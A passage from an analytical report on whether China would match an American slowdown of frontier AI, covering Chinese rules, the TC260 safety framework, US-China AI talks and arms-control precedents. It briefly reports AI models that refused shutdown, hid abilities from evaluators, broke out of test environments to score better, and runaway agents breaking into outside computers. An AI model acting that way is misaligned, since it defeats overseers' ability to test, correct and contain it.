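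The forum provides some evidence about whether China would match unilateral restraint. The heads of two leading American companies said that their companies had already slowed down, and no speaker is reported to have suggested that Chinese companies should do the same. But nobody at the forum spoke for the government. The American companies were also describing their own conduct, and a Chinese adviser who doubted them would have had no reason to recommend matching it.

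The panellists did see room for cooperation on safety, particularly through the dialogue and the incident channel that the two governments announced in September. Gong wanted both sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Gao said that cooperating with the United States would speed up AI progress.

### What Chinese leaders mean by human control

These objections to slowing down may seem inconsistent with official calls to keep AI under human control. Xi made such a call in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that he also said "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI's development. The Foreign Ministry's transcript for that day, *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026), gives the title of his speech, which translates roughly as "Working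 together to build a just and reasonable system of global AI governance".

However, a government can require that people be able to supervise AI systems and shut them down while still wanting companies to build better ones as fast as possible. At the same conference, Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Hajdari describes this as a public posture of openness rather than restraint. Amodei's argument for pacing also depends on the claim that safety work cannot keep up at the present speed. Xi could believe that humans must stay in control without accepting that claim.

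Chen Yixin seems to have a different idea of control. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that he recently described unchecked misuse of AI as a possible threat to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. A government can deal with much of that by supervising what its own companies release, without an agreement with the United States and while still supporting faster development. The article concludes that Beijing treats domestic security and the international race as separate matters and is not yet willing to accept outside limits on development.

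Hanania asks in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* why a state so willing to suppress possible harms is not already trying to slow AI research. As an example of this suppression, he mentions a Chinese version of a video game trailer that blurred out smoking, dancing and cleavage. Chinese leaders may not believe that advanced AI could escape control. Or they may believe it but see no point in slowing down alone while the United States stays ahead.

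### Two ways to read the refusal

One reading is that China's leaders want rapid AI development for the sake of growth and national power, and would refuse a limit even if it treated both countries equally. Gao's remark is the clearest support for this reading. Guo's answer also fits, since his alternative to the American proposal was more development. In August, a month before Amodei's essay, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that core model capability and advanced chips were unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she recommended common methods of testing models, including tests of whether AI agents depart from human objectives, because neither side would have to reveal its most sensitive technology. A limit on frontier training would affect the capabilities she expected both governments to protect.

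The other reading is that Beijing is rejecting a proposal that would keep it in second place. The Global Times editors objected to the terms, attacking the chip controls and the plan to widen the gap before negotiating. Xin likewise objects to locking in advantages, and Salib expects China to refuse permanent second place. China also has a recent reason to think it can catch up. Hajdari cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

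Amodei's language may have made a refusal more likely. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China will not negotiate after being called authoritarian and a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He concedes that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would decide.

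Complaints about unfair terms are weak evidence for the second reading because they don't commit the government to anything. A government that would never slow down would still have good reason to blame the terms, since that looks more reasonable than a flat refusal. Gao's remark is not conclusive either. He was responding to American executives who wanted a slower pace and continued export controls, and he may have been stating a priority for present conditions. An adviser who puts development first could still accept an equal limit if he thought the alternative was a dangerous race.

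The readings make different predictions about what Beijing would say if the terms changed. The statements in this table are hypothetical.

| What a Chinese official might say | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| China will not limit its frontier models even if both countries accept the same ceiling | Beijing rejects slowing as such |
| China would discuss a limit if Washington relaxed its chip controls | Beijing rejects second place |
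| China would accept a shared ceiling but not an equal cut in speed | Beijing rejects second place |
| China would ban systems that rewrite their goals but refuse every other limit on training | Beijing mostly rejects slowing, with an exception for one danger |
| AI governance should be fair, open and inclusive | Either reading |

Guo's statement belongs in the last row. So does his colleague Mao Ning's remark in June that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). Xin's comment is closer to the statements about second place, but he did not say that China would accept a limit if it were fair. Even a statement from one of the first four rows would be only talk, but American negotiators could learn from it which terms were worth testing.

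None of the Chinese officials and advisers quoted here has named conditions for a mutual slowdown, such as how much computing power each side could use, what China would want in return, or who would carry out the inspections. Gao named a type of system to restrict, and Xin named something governance should not do. The non-binding October commentary in Global Times went further by accepting "reciprocal constraints" in principle.

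Private discussions may have gone further. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a research centre at Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. The published results it mentions are interim reports on the project and each side's studies of AI terminology. The participants could well have discussed what a fair limit would look like in that time, but agreeing on definitions does not settle the terms of a slowdown.

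## What China has restricted at home

Chinese rules can be better evidence than Chinese statements because rules burden companies. A rule that makes a company delete a chatbot feature shows that Beijing is willing to overrule its AI industry. A rule would show that Beijing might also hold back frontier AI only if it limited how capable the next model can be. Most Chinese rules limit only what AI products may produce and how people may use them.

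### Binding rules on content and use

The main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that offer generated text or images to the Chinese public must respect "core socialist values" and use lawfully obtained training data. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators had approved it.

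The five-month delay hurt Baidu, but the company used some of that time to upgrade the model behind the chatbot. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model as powerful as it likes and face these rules only when it wants to release it. Like longer safety testing in America, the Measures delay the release of products rather than the development of more capable models.

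The rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, had more visible effects. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them in April because it worried about people becoming attached to chatbots that imitate human personalities. Providers must warn against excessive use and step in when they detect addiction. They may not produce content that triggers extreme emotions in minors or encourages dependence that damages real relationships. They also may not train models on sensitive conversations.

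Companies withdrew products before the deadline. ByteDance announced that custom personas on Doubao, China's most popular chatbot with over 300 million monthly users, would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba set 10 July as the date for withdrawing Qwen's human-like agents, and Tencent had already acted on Yuanbao in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The most popular personas on these platforms included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. Some companies complained that rigid rules would impede innovation.

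The companies gave up less than the list of withdrawn products suggests, at least in ByteDance's case, because its notice directed users to a separate companion app. None of the reported provisions limits how capable the underlying model may be. The ban on training with sensitive conversations comes closest, but developers can use other data. California also requires companion chatbot providers to block conversations about suicide and self-harm. The Chinese rules are no more a sign that Beijing would slow frontier AI than California's are a sign that Washington would.

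Chinese policy on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, deals with dangers closer to those that worry advocates of pacing. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world.

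All this takes engineering work and could delay a release. But a developer can comply by putting better controls around a more capable agent, and good controls might let it release that agent sooner.

### The safety framework and its September update

China's most direct official discussion of runaway AI is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies do not have to obey. TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published the first version in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the changes in a television interview that the news site 华侨网 reprinted in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The first version focused on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use, the second added effects on jobs and ethics, and the third gives more attention to agents and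 robots.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people might be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of this process. Amodei had called for pacing two days earlier for much the same reason. The framework also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

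Their response is very different from Amodei's. For catastrophic risks, they recommend research into principles that countries could agree on. They call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence that gives development and security equal weight. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the call for equal weight the next day, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

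Wen said the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. It can also lead to firmer requirements. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis in OhmyNews, describes how the framework's contents pass into national standards, then industry rules, then company practice. The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve high-risk operations.

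OhmyNews slightly overstates the contrast when it concludes that China regulates what AI does, whereas Americans argue about how powerful it is. TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, so regulators could attach stricter duties to the most intelligent systems. To limit frontier AI this way, they would still have to choose a threshold and make it binding.

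Chinese standards-writers also list foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because such controls can cut off chips, software and tools. If Washington offered to slow down but kept its chip controls, it would leave one of these officially listed risks in place.

### What companies have promised

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, made the promise that comes closest to a limit on capability. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold and faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. Zhipu is not known to have stopped a model for this reason.

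In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their safety work. These promises required some staff time and computing power but did not limit what the companies could build.

China also has a frontier-risk framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that models should not cross, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Under the framework, a developer would have to suspend development or deployment of a model that crossed a red line. This would restrict frontier AI if companies adopted the framework and regulators enforced it. In 2025 METR, an American organisation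 that tests AI systems, listed twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the industry urgently needed a systematic framework for action on safety.

### The AI law that China has not passed

A national AI law could turn such ideas into duties. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Its 2026 plan promised to speed up comprehensive legislation "for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But the plan lists no AI law among the 14 drafts that the government intended to submit to the legislature, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The legislature's annual report promised only "further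 research" on the subject, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026).

On 4 November the business magazine Caixin reported that China still had no unified national AI law and that Beijing would speed up its work on one. Two days later the legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (People's Daily, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The legislature has so far moved faster on AI diplomacy than on AI law.

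The AI law might not restrict developers much even if it passes. In May, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, presented it as a way to bolster technological innovation, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. The AI provisions in the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for risk monitoring and better ethical rules, but they also commit the state to supporting research on algorithms and building computing infrastructure.

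| Measure | Binding? | Cost to Chinese developers | Limit on frontier capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Yes | Content controls, assessments and later releases | No |
| Human-like AI rules, 2026 | Yes | Withdrawn features and checks for addiction | No |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Partly; a mandatory standard is in draft | Monitoring and controls on agents | No, it concerns their behaviour |
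| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Depends on how regulators use it | No binding limit |
| Zhipu's Seoul commitment, 2024 | No | Possibly large if a model crossed its threshold | Only in extreme cases, and voluntarily |
| Industry commitments, 2024 | No | Safety staff and testing | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | No | Possibly large for a developer that adopted it | Only beyond its red lines |
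| National AI law | Not yet passed | Unknown | Unknown |

### Policies that push AI forward

While regulators were writing these rules, China's leaders were telling the whole country to develop and use AI faster. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls on China to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology and to make decisive advances in the most important fields, according to GDN Online. These goals cover technology in general, but AI is one of the plan's main subjects. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government pledged "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced fields.

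Much of the plan concerns spreading AI through the economy. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing puts broad practical use ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. A separate manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for the deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in factories.

But the plan also supports work on capability itself, including high-performance AI chips, new model architectures and research on core algorithms, according to AI News. It gives priority to what Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes, so the military has its own reasons to want better models. A cap on frontier training would therefore conflict with more than one government goal, even if Beijing cared mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals.

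Beijing has sometimes hindered its frontier developers for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to rely on Chinese chips. Fewer foreign chips can mean less computing power, so the order came closer to restraining AI development than the companion rules did. But its purpose was to make China a stronger competitor later, so it is poor evidence that Beijing would accept slower development for safety.

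### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting global dominance. In his 2026 chapter *The most dangerous fiction*, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, he writes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China could compete hard in AI without having that aim.

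According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares such lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. It also points out that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

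Chinese policy gives the argument some support too. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies without a single winner. In the five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a government said to be staking its future on that technology. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so it may refer more to wide usefulness than to superhuman ability. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which would be odd if they thought they were building a decisive weapon.

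These sources are less independent than they look. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author and Transformer's editor, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

The plan also contains some evidence against his view. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is one cautious sentence, which is not enough to show that China is racing to build AGI, but the government has now stated in writing an interest that its AI+ strategy left out.

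The argument fits Chinese companies much less well. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI and that its main obstacle was access to advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point. He said the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans in every respect, which is the kind of system that advocates of pacing fear most.

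Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest only a fraction of what Western ones do, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba's $53 billion plan makes the gap look less decisive. Transformer also notes that Chinese researchers disagree about how to reach AGI, but this disagreement is not about whether to pursue it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that making language models larger will be enough and thinks that an AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

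Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI attributes China's emphasis on applications partly to its resources. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, but the country has strong industry and plenty of industrial data. If she is right, China's apparent lack of interest in a race comes partly from scarcity and could change if Chinese companies got more chips.

So Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is fairly convincing about the Chinese government but not about several of China's leading companies. A government that does not want superintelligence would give up little by agreeing to ban it, so its agreement would be weak evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices. A cap on all frontier training would be harder to accept because it could hold back the general-purpose models that China wants for its economy. Beijing would also have to restrain companies whose leaders have publicly set superintelligence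 as a goal.

### Whether any measure caps frontier training

No published Chinese measure found so far sets a binding limit on how much computing power a company may use to train a model or on how capable the model may become. The September framework did not change this because it is not legally enforceable. Zhipu's promise and the Shanghai framework both provide for stopping development only if a model seems too dangerous, regardless of what American companies do, and compliance is voluntary.

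The government could have imposed a limit privately, as it did with its instruction about Nvidia chips, which became public only through a newspaper. If it did, the limit has not kept Chinese models weak. The Standard reports that in August Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A month earlier, Hugging Face used another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

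The withdrawal of AI companions is good evidence that Beijing can make its largest technology companies remove popular features within about three months. It is weaker evidence that Beijing could enforce a limit on training. An official can open a chatbot and check whether a feature has gone, but a training run happens inside a data centre and may leave no public trace until the company releases the model. China's system relies on duties placed on developers, security assessments and outside testing. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but Beijing has not.

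The United States has made no offer for China to match, so the lack of a Chinese cap is weak evidence about whether China would reciprocate. A cap is most likely to appear in the mandatory standard for agents or the national AI law. If either required companies to get permission before training a model above a certain size or capability, China would have the legal means to match an American slowdown.

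## What the two governments have agreed on AI

If China were going to match an American limit, it would most likely do so through an agreement between the two governments, because each could make its own restraint depend on the other's. Since 2023 they have endorsed the same declaration on the dangers of AI, held a round of official talks in Geneva, affirmed human control of nuclear weapons and discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Two of these steps concern how armed forces use AI, but none limits how capable a model either country may build.

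### Declarations with many signatories

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and agreed to study the risks together. They said companies building the most powerful systems had a strong responsibility to make them safe. But they left each country to write its own policies and named no level of capability or risk at which a company would have to stop development.

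China has accepted since the 2023 summit that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but it defended its right to build that AI at the same summit. Its representative, vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, said there that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

Ministers went a little further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would count as severe. China took part in the summit but did not sign this statement, although Zhipu signed the separate commitments for companies. The ministers' statement was not binding, and Beijing may have had diplomatic reasons for not signing. Still, the statement came closer to a limit on capability than any of the other declarations.

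In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Whether a country signs such a text seems to depend mostly on who is hosting and how much the text requires, so counting signatures is a poor way to judge whether either country would accept limits on AI.

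### Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement, only separate accounts. The Americans, from the National Security Council and the State Department, said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America, said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. It also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

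Neither side reported proposing a limit on frontier models. There was no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

The statement on nuclear weapons began as an American idea. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to promise the same. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting.

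This agreement on nuclear weapons is the closest thing to reciprocity in the official record on AI. The United States restricted itself, asked China to do the same, and China agreed about two years after the American promise. But neither country gave up much. There was no sign that either leader wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the Chinese Communist Party's concern with control gives it its own reasons not to. Biden and Xi also arranged no inspections, and the promise doesn't limit how fast either country can train AI models.

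### Beijing, May 2026

Official contact on AI resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, but neither government emphasized it at first. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market, but does not mention AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention AI either when he spoke to reporters as the visit ended. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), he named eight fields in which the presidents wanted more exchanges, including public health, agriculture and tourism.

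China confirmed the AI talks four days later, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about them at a press briefing. He said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already said so publicly, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026) notes. Neither report identifies which side proposed the dialogue.

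Guo said the two countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". The first of these aims is hard to reconcile with slowing AI development.

Specialists disagreed about how much the new talks would achieve. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of experts on US-China technology relations, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

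### Washington, September 2026

The incident channel was largely Bessent's project. He focused on creating it when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At those meetings, in New York, the two sides discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

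Trump had ruled out anything more ambitious before the summit. He wrote in a post that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes the post, along with Xi saying that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Xi's remark is compatible with Trump's claim about China's position, but Trump was arguing against regulation at home, and claiming that China agreed helped his argument.

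The two governments then published separate texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains the full Chinese version.

| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
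| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Limit on frontier AI | None | None |

The texts are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it too. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept to "AI" in its own text. The difference could matter later because researchers use "super intelligence" much more narrowly. An agreement to limit "SI" might cover every chatbot or no existing system, depending on which definition the reader used.

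The channel's purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz reported that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to tell the other. It would be most useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack, if an American company's runaway agents broke into computers in China. Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack and explain how to stop it. But the published texts do not require a company to inform its government or a government to pass on a warning.

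The passage on AI contains no quantity, and its only deadline is for the next conversation. The two governments were more precise about coal. According to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a reprint of the American fact sheet, China will import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Apart from the exchange of testing methods, he hoped the two sides would discuss how to keep human judgement in command of AI. He did not mention slowing down, and he expected the two countries to go on competing.

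On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for more "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. According to China's account, both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when the article came out. In a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders that day, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI.

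Xi's words went further than anything Trump said, but coordination against safety risks could mean anything from sharing test results to agreeing on a limit. Xi also had a reason besides safety to be agreeable. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. Xi could therefore have offered cooperation on safety to stay on good terms with Trump, even if he wanted no limit on AI.

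The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which no "major military operation" may start without human involvement.

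These versions differ greatly. A drone that picked its own target during a battle would break a rule covering any military decision. It might not break a rule covering only the launch of major operations, since a person could have approved the operation beforehand. Global Times' report of what Xi said does not mention a military understanding. The Lima statement was much narrower, but both governments had published it.

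Even the broadest version would restrict the use of AI in war but not the development of more powerful models. Bessent made the same point to CNBC, saying that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

No follow-up meeting on AI appears to have taken place in November, although in their texts China had promised one that month and Washington had promised one by then. Officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the meeting, since Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. If they did not, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves on AI. The new chip rules might explain a delay, but it is not known which side caused it, so it would be unfair to count the missing meeting against China alone.

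Trump and Xi had one more chance to meet in 2026, at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The State Department announced on 12 November that Xi would attend, but Beijing had not yet confirmed it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). AsiaOne's report in late November listed the tariff cuts and the trade truce as the remaining business for Miami, but not a limit on AI.

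### Whether these steps are worth anything

An author at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI. A fair amount of evidence suggests that it is reluctant to make them. China stayed out of the Seoul statement on risk thresholds. In Geneva its officials complained about American restrictions, and in September it agreed to exchange views. A sceptic could add that talks give Beijing a place to press for weaker chip controls while its companies catch up.

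But the American record is just as thin. Trump went into the September summit saying he wanted to leave AI as it was, so Beijing had no robust commitment to turn down. The judgement about whether China would keep its commitments is even harder to test, because China has never made a commitment on frontier AI that it could break. Any evidence about its reliability has to come from other fields, such as arms control.

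Supporters of the talks see them as confidence-building measures, non-binding steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) took this view in September. They accepted that the summit had produced no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups because these could stop disputes from escalating.

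I̶t is possible to agree with both sides.

The talks could prevent a war over a runaway AI agent without slowing either country's work on more capable agents. They help most in a crisis, so a year without one would not show that they had failed. Their value also depends on each government answering the other's calls. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

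### Why a hotline is easier to accept than a limit

A hotline requires some staff and a secure line, and either government can stop answering it at any time. A limit on frontier training would require most of what a hotline does not, such as cancelling training runs, letting inspectors into data centres and telling companies to hold back. It would also hurt the side that kept to it if the other cheated, whereas a government that uses a hotline honestly loses little if its rival does not.

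Countries that intend to keep racing have good reason to want a hotline, because they are the most likely to have a dangerous accident. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for years. In the earlier example of the official, suppose that a government willing to match Western restraint would agree to a hotline 98% of the time and an unwilling one 95%. China's agreement would then raise the official's estimate from 30% to about 31%.

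A hotline could make a slowdown slightly harder to reach. In the assurance game, the threshold for restraint was 50%. If the hotline makes a mutual race less dangerous, so that it is worth 2.5 instead of 2, and changes nothing else, a side that holds back alone loses 1.5 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 1.5 / (1.5 + 1), or 60%. If the hotline improves every outcome equally, the threshold stays at 50%. But regular contact might make each side more confident that the other would hold back, so the overall effect could go either way.

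Washington would learn more from Beijing using the channel than it did from Beijing agreeing to it. For example, Beijing might report that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control before anyone abroad had noticed, which would embarrass a Chinese company and invite demands for tighter rules. If a government willing to slow down would do this 40% of the time and an unwilling one 15%, the official's belief that Beijing is willing would rise from 30% to about 53%. If an unwilling government would do it 30% of the time, the belief would rise only to about 36%. The higher rate is plausible because even a government with no interest in slowing down would want to avoid retaliation for an attack it had not ordered.

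## How China responded to restraint in arms, cyber and climate policy

China's record in other fields is the best available evidence of how it responds when the United States limits itself or proposes a joint limit. In the five relevant cases, China accepted limits on nuclear tests, commercial hacking and greenhouse gas emissions. It refused the limit on anti-satellite missile tests and broke off talks about nuclear arsenals.

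### Anti-satellite missile tests

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the ground and smash a satellite into debris. It invited other countries to make the same promise, but its own did not depend on theirs. Of the five cases, this is the closest to the unilateral restraint that Bessent argues against.

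China did not join the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023). They did not include China, Russia or India, the only countries besides the United States to have demonstrated such a weapon. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed a moratorium on these tests by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The United States voted for it and India abstained. China voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.

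Sooi interviewed officials from several governments, including China's, and found that the resolution's opponents gave very similar reasons. They wanted a legally binding treaty first, thought the resolution was too narrow, or thought it did nothing for their security. The complaint about narrowness is partly fair, because the moratorium stops tests but lets countries build and keep the missiles. Sooi also found that geopolitics sometimes mattered more than the text. For example, the Central African Republic voted for the draft in committee and against it a few weeks later.

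The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, using a missile-defence interceptor, and it could still test interceptors against other targets. A Chinese official could reasonably have seen the pledge as an attempt to stop other countries from running tests that Washington no longer needed.

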